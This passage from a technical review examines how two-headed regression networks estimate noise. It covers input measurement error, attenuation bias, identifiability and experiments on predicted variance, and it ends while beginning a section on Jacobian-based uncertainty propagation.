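Another proposed property is that epistemic uncertainty should depend on how far apart the predictions are, not on where they lie. If two networks predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for a class, the entropy measure gives 0.03 bits. For 0.8 and 1.0, which are just as far apart, it gives 0.11 bits. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) replaces entropy with variance, which is 0.01 in both cases. Regression ensembles already use variances, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to them.

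Wimmer and colleagues make another argument that does apply to regression. The aleatoric estimate is an average over plausible models, so uncertainty about which model is right makes the noise estimate uncertain too. An average variance of 0.25 may come from five networks that all predict 0.25, or from networks whose predicted variances range from 0.05 to 0.45. The standard formula gives the same noise estimate for both. Reporting the spread of the predicted variances would at least show the difference.

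In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two words can cover. "Aleatoric uncertainty" may refer to the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited training data, or the model's current estimate of that uncertainty. These can all differ. On this account, much of the entanglement in the experiments comes from inaccurate estimates made from limited data.

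Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, which is the variance if the loss is squared error. How much of it can be reduced depends on the learning method and on which data an engineer plans to collect. In the example with a total variance of 1.25, the error of the mean accounts for 1.00. If that error arose because the model can only draw straight lines, more data would not remove it, but a more flexible model could. An engineer can't tell from the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" which change would help. The long-run reduction can rarely be computed, so they recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data. That estimate still relies on the model to simulate the data.

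Young reaches a related conclusion by proof. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. In Young's coin-flip example, the usual measure classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic, yet more of the same data doesn't reduce it. The measure and the definition therefore can't both be right if "reducible" means reducible by more of the same data. Young accepts that some other data would reduce the uncertainty, but points out that this makes reducibility depend on the available data, and proposes three categories: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and uncertainty that only a different source of data removes.

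Another paper called *Position* (2025), by Kirchhof and colleagues, rejects the two categories for chatbots and other language-model agents. For instance, an ambiguous question may leave uncertainty that no training can remove, but the agent can resolve it by asking a follow-up question. The paper accepts that the split has been useful in more structured tasks such as classification. Its objection applies less to a regression network that receives fixed inputs and can't request more information.

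For two-headed networks, the criticism of the categories is mostly a reason to be specific about what the network estimates. "The variance of y given these inputs" is well defined, and 1.25 is a bad estimate of it where the noise is 0.25, whatever terminology is used. An engineer can't tell from that number whether to collect more data, change the model or measure something else.

### Noise that a missing variable would explain

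Variation that looks like noise can become predictable when something else is measured. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the target given the inputs, and everything else as epistemic. Its example is a roll of a fair die, which is pure noise to somebody who knows nothing about the throw. Exact measurements of the die's position and motion would make the result predictable and reduce the noise to zero.

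In the straight-line example, y = 2x + e, suppose that temperature explains part of the error:

e = 0.4t + u

Here t is the temperature, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and u is the remaining error, with variance 0.09. If t is unrelated to x, a network that receives only x should output a noise variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and one that also receives t should output 0.09.

If temperature is correlated with x, leaving it out of the inputs changes both outputs. With a correlation of 0.6, x partly predicts temperature, so the mean head learns a slope of 2.24 instead of 2, and the variance head learns a variance of about 0.19. Both values are correct for predicting y from x under these conditions. But if somebody later holds the temperature constant, the slope of 2.24 is wrong, and the network still outputs a variance of about 0.19.

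A larger network doesn't solve the problem. Gruber and colleagues reject the common view that engineers can ignore model uncertainty once a network is flexible enough to represent any function. That view assumes that all relevant inputs are available and measured without error. An input measured with error is a partly missing variable, and the lost information about y again appears as noise in the variance head's output.

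## What do the two heads learn when the noise is in the inputs?

Suppose the network receives a reading z = x + d, where x is the true input and d is the input error. The target still depends on the true input, so y = f(x) + e. The two heads still learn the mean and variance of the target at each reading, but examples with the same reading can now have different true inputs, which changes both outputs.

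### The general result

Take all the examples with the same reading z. Each has its own true input x and its own output error e. If the output errors average zero and have nothing to do with the input errors, they drop out of the average target, and the mean head learns

E[y | z] = E[f(x) | z]

The targets scatter both because the output errors differ and because the true inputs differ. If the output noise has a constant variance σ², the variance head learns

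Var(y | z) = σ² + Var(f(x) | z)

*DnNP* (2026), which proposes a network for noisy inputs, derives the same two formulas. Gruber and colleagues show that if the output noise varies with the true input, σ² becomes an average over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. The variance head's output therefore includes the average effect of input noise on y.

A simpler version holds when the true inputs behind a reading lie close together. Call their mean m and their variance v. Over such a short stretch, f is nearly a straight line with slope f′(m), and

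E[y | z] ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m)·v

Var(y | z) ≈ σ² + f′(m)²·v

If the input noise is small compared with the spread of the true inputs, v is close to the variance of the input noise. The predicted variance is then roughly the output noise variance plus the squared slope times the input noise variance.

The squared slope makes the predicted variance depend on the input even when both kinds of noise have constant size. An input error with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the variance where the slope is 1, and 0.25 where the slope is 5. A high predicted variance may therefore reflect a steep function rather than a worse instrument.

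The f″ (curvature) term shifts the mean. For f(x) = x² with m = 0 and v = 0.1, the mean head learns 0.1, although f(0) = 0. The slope at 0 is zero, so the approximation adds nothing to the variance, but the exact addition is 2v² = 0.02.

### The straight line with a noisy input

In the running example, y = 2x + e, the true input x has variance 1 and the output noise e has variance 0.25. If we add an input error with variance 1, the input readings have variance 2.

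A reading of 2 could come from a true input of 1 with an error of +1, or from a true input of 3 with an error of −1. The two errors are equally likely, but true inputs near 1 are about 55 times as common as true inputs near 3. The true inputs behind a reading are therefore closer to zero, on average, than the reading itself. If everything is normally distributed and the input noise has variance s², they have mean λz and variance λs², where

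λ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + s²)

This λ is the *attenuation factor*. In the example it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the true inputs behind a reading z have mean z/2 and variance 0.5. The mean head learns 2 · z/2 = z, a slope of 1 instead of 2. The variance head learns 4 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25.

The small-noise shortcut fails here. With the full input variance of 1, it gives 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25. This is the total variance of the targets, which would be the correct result if the readings carried no information about them.

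Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, derives the same factor from the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of input and target divided by the variance of the input. Independent input errors leave the covariance unchanged but add s² to the variance, so the slope shrinks. Errors in the target change neither quantity on average, so they do not flatten the line.

| Standard deviation of input noise | Attenuation factor | Learned slope | Predicted variance |
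|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.45 |

More data won't restore the slope, because the formula doesn't depend on sample size. A more flexible model doesn't help either. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) found that a neural network trained on noisy readings of a straight line follows the same curve.

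How much this matters depends on the ratio of the noise to the spread of the true inputs. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) gives the example of a single feature in stellar spectra whose brightness varies between stars by about a tenth of the signal. The attenuation factor is 0.99 if the measurement error is a hundredth of the signal, and 0.5 if the error is a tenth, which is common for faint stars.

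In the running example, the outputs are correct as predictions of y from the reading. When the reading is 2, the targets have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.25, and the 95% interval from −0.94 to 4.94 contains 95% of them. The errors appear when the examples are grouped by true input instead. At a true input of 2, the targets average 4, but the predictions average only 2. The predictions are too low for high true inputs and too high for low ones.

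*DnNP* proves that a network with noisy inputs cannot match the right distribution if its output variance is fixed at σ². In the running example, fixing the variance at 0.25 instead of 2.25 would give the targets about one-eighteenth of the correct density, as a geometric mean, even with the best predicted mean. *DnNP* calls this gap irreducible, but the proof does not cover networks that learn their variance. The targets at each reading in the example are exactly normal, so an ideal two-headed network would match their distribution. If f is curved, such a network would still match the mean and variance, but not the exact shape of the distribution.

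With several inputs, the network attributes part of a noisy input's effect to the others, as Gruber and colleagues note. Suppose the network also receives a second input, measured without error, that has a correlation of 0.6 with x but no effect of its own on y. Because the second input helps estimate x, the mean head learns a slope of about 0.78 on the noisy reading and 0.73 on the second input. The predicted variance falls to 1.81. The forecast is better, but anyone who reads the slopes as effects would conclude that the second input matters nearly as much as x.

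### Noisy inputs or noisy outputs?

The predicted variance of 2.25 consists of 2 from the input noise and 0.25 from the output noise. Nothing in the data reveals this division. Suppose instead that the inputs are exact and have variance 2, that the true slope is 1 and that the output noise has variance 2.25. The inputs and targets are again jointly normal with mean zero, and their variances and covariance are the same as before:

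- The variance of the inputs is 1 + 1 = 2 in the running example and 2 in the alternative.
- The variance of the targets is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 in the running example and 2 + 2.25 = 4.25 in the alternative.
- The covariance is 2 × 1 = 2 in the running example and 1 × 2 = 2 in the alternative.

Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution completely, so the two situations produce exactly the same data. A million examples, or a billion, would not tell them apart. Many other combinations fit equally well:

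| Variance of true inputs | Variance of input noise | True slope | Variance of output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.125 | 0 |

The data supply three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the model has four unknowns, so the data show only that the slope lies between 1 and 2.125. A two-headed network's outputs always match the first row, because it treats its inputs as exact. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, make the same point about ordinary regression networks, which cannot quantify the input noise separately because a single output variance has to account for both kinds of noise.

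### When the data can settle the question

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data would determine it. One extra piece of information is enough to identify the slope in the running example. If we know the input noise has variance 1, the true inputs must have variance 2 − 1 = 1. The attenuation factor is then 0.5, the slope is 1/0.5 = 2 and the output noise is 2.25 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.25. Knowing only the ratio of the two noise levels is also enough, since the four rows above all have different ratios.

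Two independent readings of the same true input can supply the missing number, because they can be used to estimate the input noise just as repeated targets can be used to estimate the output noise. The second reading also gives the slope directly. Its covariance with the target is 2 and its covariance with the first reading is 1, because the independent errors add nothing to either, and 2/1 is the true slope. Economists call the second reading an *instrument*. Any other variable can serve as one if it is related to the true input and unrelated to the errors. Schennach (2012) reviews these methods in *Measurement error in nonlinear models*, along with the use of validation data, a subset of cases in which the true input has also been measured.

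Sometimes the data are enough on their own. Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, worked out when this is possible for a straight line. Ben-Moshe (2014), in *Identification and Estimation of Errors-in-Variables Using Nonnormality of the Unobserved Regressors*, summarizes the condition for one input with independent errors: the slope is identified if and only if the true input is not normal, or neither of the errors is. Distributions that are not normal carry information beyond their variances and covariances. If the true inputs are skewed, for example, and all variables have mean zero, then

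E[z·y²] / E[z²·y] = slope

The noise averages out of both the numerator and the denominator. With normal inputs both are zero, and the formula gives no answer.

Estimates of this kind need a lot of data. Ben-Moshe simulated 1,000 observations with two noisy inputs, each with a true coefficient of 1. Ordinary least squares estimates of the first coefficient averaged between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the input distribution. Ben-Moshe's own estimator averaged between 1.00 and 1.02, but its estimates varied three to four times as much from one dataset to the next. A method based on skewness failed when the inputs were symmetrically distributed, averaging 0.83 with a standard error of 1.47.

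Curved relations are often easier to identify in principle. Schennach and Hu (2012), in *Nonparametric identification and semiparametric estimation of classical measurement error models*, prove that, under some smoothness conditions, inputs and targets alone identify the relation unless it belongs to a narrow family of special cases. The best-known case is a straight line with normal variables.

A two-headed network has no output for the true input. Even when trained on a curved relation, it still fits a curve and a variance to the noisy readings, so it won't necessarily separate the two kinds of noise. The proofs also assume that the output noise is independent of the true input. Ben-Moshe proves that without this assumption the slope is no longer identified, even for inputs that are not normal. But the purpose of a variance head is to let the output noise depend on the input, so an engineer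 who wants to separate the two kinds of noise has to give up some of that flexibility or find outside information.

A model that does include the true input can fail too. Martin and Elster built one and found that when the size of the input noise was learned without constraint, the estimate often fell to zero. They therefore fixed the ratio of input noise to output noise in advance.

### A different sensor or a different population

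The mean head's slope and the predicted variance both depend on how noisy the inputs were during training. Suppose somebody trains the network from the running example and then replaces the sensor. The network still predicts z with a standard deviation of 1.5, whatever the new sensor is like. The actual error is

y − z = 2x + e − (x + d) = x + e − d

and its variance is 1 + 0.25 + s².

| Input noise in use (standard deviation) | Predicted standard deviation | Actual root-mean-square error | Coverage of the 95% interval | Error after retraining |
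|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 95% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.29 | 80% | 1.86 |

With the worse sensor, one target in five falls outside an interval that should miss one in twenty. With the perfect sensor, the network misses most of the possible improvement in accuracy. Its error falls from 1.50 to 1.12, while a retrained network would reach 0.50. Its intervals contain 99% of targets overall, but far fewer at extreme inputs. At x = 3 the targets average 6 and the interval ends at 5.94, so it contains only about 45% of them. Gruber and colleagues name this combination, noisy inputs in training and exact ones in use, as the main case in which a forecaster needs the true relation.

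A single reading does not show whether the sensor has changed. Over many readings, their variance would fall from 2 to 1 with the perfect sensor and rise to 5 with the worse one, but a change in the true inputs could have the same effect.

A change in the true inputs is enough to spoil the predictions, even if the sensor stays the same. Suppose we apply the network to a population whose true inputs average 3 instead of 0. The targets now average 6, but the predictions average 3, because the network's slope of 1 is correct only for the population it was trained on. A network that had learned the true line would still be right on average.

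### Sensors of mixed quality

Many datasets combine readings from better and worse instruments. Suppose half of the training readings are exact, the other half have an input error with a standard deviation of 1, and no label says which are which. Near z = 0, about 59% of the readings are exact, because exact readings cluster more closely around zero. The variance head learns the weighted average of the two groups' variances, 0.59 × 0.25 + 0.41 × 2.25 ≈ 1.08. The 95% interval, ±2.04, contains practically all the targets with exact readings but only about 83% of those with noisy readings. Gruber and colleagues prove more generally that if an unrecorded variable affects the noise, intervals can be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others even when the predicted means are right.

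The predicted means are also wrong here. At a reading of 2, the targets average 4 if the reading is exact and 2 if it is noisy, but the mean head predicts about 2.7 in both cases.

If the network also receives the type of sensor as an input, it can learn a separate slope and variance for each type. A single number from a thermometer or a distance sensor doesn't show how noisy it is, but noise in a photograph shows up as grain across thousands of pixels, so a network can learn to recognize it. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) added noise to images at seven strengths, and the average output of its uncertainty estimator rose with the strength of the noise.

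### When somebody wants the true relation

People often want to know f(x), the value at the true input without output noise, rather than the recorded target y. For example, a doctor wants to know a patient's actual condition rather than what another imperfect test would show.

Martin and Elster argue that the output variance is the wrong measure of uncertainty about f(x). With exact inputs, enough data would determine f(x) however noisy the targets are, so its interval should shrink towards zero width. With noisy inputs, some uncertainty remains even if f is known perfectly, because the reading z doesn't determine the true input x. In the running example, f(x) given z has mean z and variance 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the correct 95% interval is z ± 2.77.

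The network's interval of z ± 2.94 is close to this only because most of the noise in this example happens to be in the inputs. If the inputs were exact and all the noise were in the targets, the network would give the same interval, but the correct one would have zero width. Choosing between the two intervals requires knowing how the noise is divided between inputs and targets, which can't be determined from the data.

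Coverage also depends strongly on the true input. The network's interval contains f(x) in 96% of cases overall, but in 99.7% at x = 0, about 83% at x = 2, and 48% at x = 3. Coverage is low at x = 3 because the predictions there average 3, while the true value is 6. The overall figure is a poor guide if the unusual cases are the important ones, such as a patient with a very high exposure.

The slope is misleading in the same way. Raising the true input by 1 raises the target by 2 on average, but the network's predictions for readings 1 apart differ by only 1.

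### When the truth scatters around the recorded value

So far, the readings have scattered around the true input, which statisticians call *classical* error. In *Berkson* error, the true input scatters around the recorded value, so x = z + d, with d independent of z. This happens when individuals are assigned their group's average. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident, where researchers estimate an average exposure for each island and the inhabitants' true doses vary around it. In radio planning, building heights have Berkson error if a map gives every building the average height of its block, and classical error if a survey measures each building imprecisely.

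Berkson error leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged. Suppose the recorded values have variance 2, like the readings in the running example, and the true inputs scatter around them with variance 1. The true inputs behind a recorded value z then average z, so the mean head learns the correct slope of 2. The variance head learns 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25. With a curved function, the mean head is still biased. For f(x) = x², it learns z² + 1 instead of z².

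Exact inputs with a slope of 2 and an output variance of 4.25 would give the same data, so the network still can't learn from the data that the noise is in the inputs. If exact values later replace the averages, the error falls to 0.5, while the predicted standard deviation stays at 2.06.

A dataset can contain both classical and Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study in which some people had individual measurements with classical error and the rest were assigned the average for their area, which introduces Berkson error. Correcting such data requires knowing which kind of error each record has. In the example above, mistaking the Berkson error for classical error and dividing the slope by an attenuation factor of 0.5 would give 4, twice the true slope.

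## What do experiments with noisy inputs show?

The formulas for the two heads describe an ideal network with unlimited data. Experiments can test how closely real networks match this ideal, and whether the variance head's output tracks noise that varies between inputs. Researchers usually add the noise themselves so they know both the true inputs and the size of the errors.

### Predictions that shrink towards the average

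Ting tested attenuation on the line from the running example, y = 2x, with an ordinary network that outputs only a mean. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and Ting trained it on 1,000 points whose true inputs were spread evenly between −5 and 5, with normally distributed noise added to each input. Ting then gave it 200 new noisy inputs and measured the slope of its predictions against the true values of y. A slope of 1 means the predictions cover the full range of the true values, and a slope of 0.5 means they cover half of it.

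| Spread of true inputs divided by noise | Slope from the attenuation formula | Slope of the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | about 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | about 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | about 0.1 |

The network had more than 4,000 weights, yet it did no better than a straight line fitted by least squares. The slope stayed the same when Ting tried a range of weight decays, and changing the amount of noise in the targets made little difference.

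A network can partly compensate for noise when several of its inputs depend on the same quantity. Ting generated 3, 10 or 30 inputs, each a scaled copy of one hidden quantity with its own independent noise. When the noise is as large as the spread of the hidden quantity, the formula for this case gives slopes of 0.22, 0.48 and 0.74 respectively, and the networks followed it closely. Independent errors tend to cancel, so a network with 30 inputs can average most of them out.

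In Ting's simulated star spectra, networks estimated a star's metallicity, its content of elements heavier than helium, from the brightness at a few neighbouring wavelengths. With a brightness error of 10%, the slope was about 0.5 for ten wavelengths and 0.2 for three. If a star has 1% of the Sun's metallicity and the training stars centre on 10%, the ten-wavelength network would estimate about 3% on average and the three-wavelength network about 6%. Both networks would make the most metal-poor stars, which are rare and scientifically valuable, look more typical than they are.

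None of these networks had a variance head. Ting argues, but does not test, that adding one would measure the scatter without removing the bias in the mean. The argument is sound, because the best mean prediction for a given reading is the same with or without a variance head.

Output noise can also flatten the plot, even when the inputs are exact. Ting compared predictions with noise-free values of y, which engineers rarely have. Suppose the inputs in the running example are exact and the output noise has a variance of 4. The ideal predictions are then 2x, with no attenuation, but their slope against the noisy targets is 4/8 = 0.5. Ting warns that people mistake attenuation for the effect of noisy labels or too few extreme examples, but anyone who plots predictions against noisy targets can also easily mistake the effect of noisy labels for attenuation.

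A later experiment, in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), put the noise in a control variable, an input that engineers include so that the network doesn't attribute its effect to something else. The network estimated the effect of an image on an outcome. A noisy control removed only part of the bias in this estimate, and the remaining bias stayed constant as the training set grew, as the theory of measurement error predicts.

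### How accurate is the predicted variance?

Nevin and colleagues tested the variance directly, with noise in either the outputs or the inputs. They used two kinds of data:

- In the tabular data, the network received a slope m and a value x and predicted y = mx. There were 90,000 training examples.
- In the image data, the network received a simulated galaxy image of 32 × 32 pixels and predicted the sum of the pixel values. There were 4,500 training images.

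In both cases y ranged from 0 to 2. The noise had one of three levels, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 in y. Two kinds of data, two places for the noise and three noise levels gave 12 experiments. Nevin and colleagues ran each one with an ensemble of ten two-headed networks, trained with the β-NLL at β = 0.5, and again with evidential regression, which estimates the noise from the four outputs of a single network.

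With output noise, the researchers knew the correct standard deviation because they had added the noise to y themselves. With input noise, they calculated it by *error propagation*, which multiplies each input error by the slope of the function and adds up the resulting variances. For the tabular data, this gives |m| times the standard deviation of the input noise. For the images, the variances of 1,024 pixels add up, so the standard deviation of the sum is √1024 = 32 times that of one pixel.

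The predicted noise rose with the added noise in every setting. Nevin and colleagues trained separate networks for each noise level, so this result shows that a network learns the average effect of the noise in its own training data, but not that a trained network's predictions would adjust if the noise changed.

The estimates were less accurate in magnitude. Seven of the 12 ensemble experiments and two of the 12 evidential ones met the criterion for good calibration. On the tabular data, the ensembles met it at medium and high noise but slightly overestimated low noise. Evidential regression mostly overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise. Both methods were least accurate on images with noisy pixels, especially at the highest noise level.

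Nevin and colleagues used an unusual criterion. They calculated the average and spread of the predicted standard deviations across all test cases, and an experiment passed if the true standard deviation lay within one spread of the average. Predictions that average 0.012 with a spread of 0.001 would therefore fail when the true value is 0.010, although they are only 20% too high. But predictions that average 0.07 with a spread of 0.04 would pass when the true value is 0.10, although they are 30% too low. The counts of seven and two measure how often the networks met this rule, not how large their errors were or whether their intervals had the right coverage.

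The "true" value for noisy inputs is also doubtful. Error propagation describes how far off the result would be if someone put the noisy inputs straight into the correct formula. A trained network doesn't just apply that formula, because it also learns which true inputs are common. The small-noise shortcut is the same calculation as error propagation, which is why it gave an added variance of 4 instead of 2 in the running example.

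The squared errors that Nevin and colleagues report for their ensembles make it possible to check this:

| Experiment | Noise variance in y, low level | Squared error, low level | Noise variance in y, high level | Squared error, high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, output noise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Tabular, input noise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0091 |
| Images, output noise | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
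| Images, input noise | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0047 |

For the noisiest pixels, the squared error was less than half of the supposed noise variance. With 500 validation images, chance would typically change this figure by only about 6%. The error is probably this low because many pixels contain almost no light from the galaxy. Summing all the pixels includes the noise from these, while a network that has learned what galaxies look like can give them little weight. A variance head that matched the network's actual errors would output a standard deviation of about 0.07 instead of 0.10, and could fail the test even though its estimate was correct.

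This measure causes the opposite problem for images with a little output noise. Their squared error was six times the noise variance, so most of it came from the network's own mistakes. A variance head trained on those errors should overestimate the noise.

The results for noisy images are therefore weak evidence against the variance head. The evidence against evidential regression is stronger, because that method also missed the true value in four of the six experiments with output noise, where the true value did not have to be calculated. All of these experiments used simple simulated data with normally distributed noise of constant size, and Nevin and colleagues caution against applying the conclusions to real datasets.

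### Can one network follow changing noise?

An earlier experiment let the noise differ from one example to the next. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, simulated a school physics experiment that works out the acceleration due to gravity, g, from a pendulum of length L and swing period T:

g = 4π²L/T²

The network received 13 inputs: the pendulum's mass, its maximum angle, one reading of its length and ten readings of its period. Each simulated pendulum had its own noise level for the period readings. The network did not receive this level but could estimate it from how much the ten readings differed. The length reading always had 2% noise.

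Caldeira and Nord compared an ensemble, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its own dropout rates, and Flipout, which draws random weights for every prediction. All the networks output a mean and a standard deviation. The table gives the correlation between the predicted noise and the noise calculated by error propagation, averaged over six runs, for three ranges of noise in the period readings.

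| Range of noise in training | Ensemble | Dropout | Flipout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1–10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 1–20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the narrowest range, every method predicted nearly the same relative uncertainty for all pendulums. Caldeira and Nord explain that networks tend to learn the average first and distinguish between examples only if the examples vary enough.

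The network has little to gain from learning to compare the readings when the noise hardly varies, which supports this explanation. If it averages the ten period readings, the uncertainty in g runs from about 2.1% to 3.7% in the narrowest range and from 2.1% to 12.8% in the widest. Following the noise perfectly, instead of predicting one constant relative uncertainty, would lower the average NLL by about 0.03 in the narrowest range and 0.22 in the widest.

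Even in the widest range, the networks overestimated low uncertainties and underestimated high ones. Caldeira and Nord attribute this to the uneven mix of noise levels in the training data, but some of this bias would occur even in an ideal network. Ten readings determine the standard deviation of the noise only to within about 25%, so an unusually large spread is partly due to chance, and the best estimate of the noise is closer to the average than the observed spread is. This is the same attenuation effect, with the noise level in place of the input.

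An ordinary calibration check can miss the failure in the first row. Caldeira and Nord point out that a network with constant relative uncertainty may still have an excellent reliability diagram (the plot of coverage against confidence level), because the diagram shows only average coverage. They recommend checking whether the predicted noise varies and, if it doesn't, adding training examples with more noise. It would also help to measure coverage separately for pendulums whose period readings agree closely and for those whose readings differ widely.

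Adding noisy examples is safer here than it would be with single readings. The ten period readings indicate which pendulums have noisy measurements, so the network can adjust its predictions for those alone. If each example had one reading and nothing indicated its quality, the extra noise would flatten the predictions for good readings too.

The single length reading has exactly this limitation, so the networks could learn only the typical effect of its noise.

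Images are a more favourable case because the noise is visible. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* tested its uncertainty estimator on images with seven levels of noise. The estimator receives both the image and the main network's prediction, so its estimate might rise only because the prediction changed. To check this, the paper paired the noisy image with the prediction for the clean one. The estimate still rose with the noise, almost as much as before, so the estimator was responding to the image itself.

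*Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar rise for a network that predicts how electrical insulation ages. As the noise in the temperature and load measurements increased to 6%, the aleatoric estimate grew steadily, while the epistemic estimate stayed fairly stable. The paper presents this as a sign of proper calibration, but an estimate can rise with the noise and still be half or twice as large as it should be.

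### Telling the network how noisy its input is

If a reading doesn't indicate its noise level, an engineer can supply that level as a second input. This input, like the sensor type in the earlier mixed-sensor example, should change both the predicted mean and variance.

In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) tested networks with two inputs of this kind. They write that early methods, including Nix and Weigend's two-headed network, do not model data uncertainty directly. This is true in that a two-headed network has no input for the size of the noise, but its variance head still learns the average effect of input noise.

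Their networks received a data point through one input and its "standard deviation" through the other. They used three tasks:

- classifying points from two interlocking half-moons
- classifying small photographs of clothing
- predicting a noisy curve, x·sin(x)

They trained with one noise level and then raised it during testing, expecting confidence to fall. On both classification tasks, confidence fell clearly for ensembles and Flipout but hardly for dropout or DropConnect. On the half-moons, they also trained with several noise levels. After training with five levels, most methods barely reacted to the second input.

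Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich conclude that most methods fail to model input uncertainty, and that ensembles model it best. They worry that a network that ignores the second input will stay confident about data far too noisy to use.

However, the second input seems to have been useless during training. The paper describes the first input as the original data point, without added noise, and the second as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About half of these draws are negative, so they can't be standard deviations, and they carried no information about the label or about any error in the first input.

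In the running example, the first input would always be the true x. The target would then average 2x with a variance of 0.25 whatever the second input was, so a network should ignore the second input. The networks trained on several noise levels may simply have learned to ignore it.

The ensembles' falling confidence has another possible explanation. Training with a single σ covers only a limited range of values for the second input, and testing with a larger σ takes the network outside that range. Ensemble members tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, even irrelevant ones. If that is what happened, the experiment measured how sensitive the ensembles were to unfamiliar values rather than whether they had learned to account for noise.

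This criticism assumes that the paper's written description is accurate. However, the illustrations show noisy photographs and noisy half-moons, and if the networks received those during training, the second input would have been somewhat more meaningful. The paper is also inconsistent elsewhere. It gives the training σ for the half-moons as both 0.2 and 0.5, and its text and captions differ on which method still reacted after training on several levels.

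The regression test provides little evidence about variance heads because its network had only a single output. The uncertainty estimates came only from differences between ensemble members or repeated passes, which estimate epistemic uncertainty. A network with mean and variance heads might have learned to use a meaningful second input to predict the variance, but the test did not include such a network.

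Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata (2021), in *The information of attribute uncertainties*, had already run an experiment in which the second input mattered. Their networks used 20 measured points along a curve to classify it as bending upwards or downwards. The researchers added noise to each point and recorded that noise's standard deviation, as an astronomer records an error bar. The error bars differed from point to point, so a network given them could rely more on the precise measurements.

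The experiment compared three kinds of input. One network received only the 20 measurements, a second received each measurement paired with its error bar, and a third received an image in which each column showed the probability distribution for one measurement. All three networks trained on 200,000 curves.

The curves were parabolas with known noise, so Rodrigues and colleagues could also calculate the probability that each curve bent the way it appeared to. The table gives the average squared difference between this probability and the one derived from the network's confidence.

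| Standard deviation of the noise | Measurements only | With error bars | As an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.0059 | 0.0052 | 0.0026 |
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.0386 | 0.0087 | 0.0064 |

When the noise varied widely, the network without error bars typically missed the correct probability by about 20 percentage points, and the network with them by about 9. The first network's confidence had almost no relation to the correct probability, and it was often very confident about curves it classified wrongly. The error bars also improved accuracy, bringing it close to that of a least-squares fit that weights each point by its precision.

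Their formulas for an idealized estimate of the curvature show why the range of the noise matters so much. In the second row of the table, ignoring the error bars makes the variance of that estimate about four times as large as it needs to be. In the first row, where all the points are almost equally noisy, ignoring the error bars makes the variance only about 4% larger than it needs to be.

The network without error bars performed much worse than the others at every training-set size that Rodrigues and colleagues tried. It could learn how noisy measurements are on average, but not which points on a new curve to trust.

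Error bars did not noticeably improve accuracy when the network could work them out from the measurements. In another version of the task, the noise followed a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts such as the number of photons that reach a detector. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, so the network can estimate the error bar from the count itself. All three networks had practically the same accuracy.

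These results come from classifiers, and the supplied error bars were always correct. A comparable regression test would give a two-headed network noisy readings together with their error bars. The earlier mixed-sensor example suggests how much the error bars might help. The best single line through all the readings has a mean squared error of 1.58, and a network that is given the sensor behind each reading can reduce this to 1.25.

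## Can known input noise be carried through a trained network?

Input error bars help only a network that received them in training. For a network that is already trained, an engineer who knows the sensor's noise, from its datasheet or repeated readings, can instead calculate how much that noise makes the prediction vary. This is usually called *uncertainty propagation*. It requires no retraining and works even if the network has no variance head.

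### The Taylor rule

The simplest method is the error propagation described earlier, which multiplies the input variance by the squared slope. With several inputs and outputs, the slopes form a matrix called the *Jacobian*, J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input errors, the output covariance is

Σ_out ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

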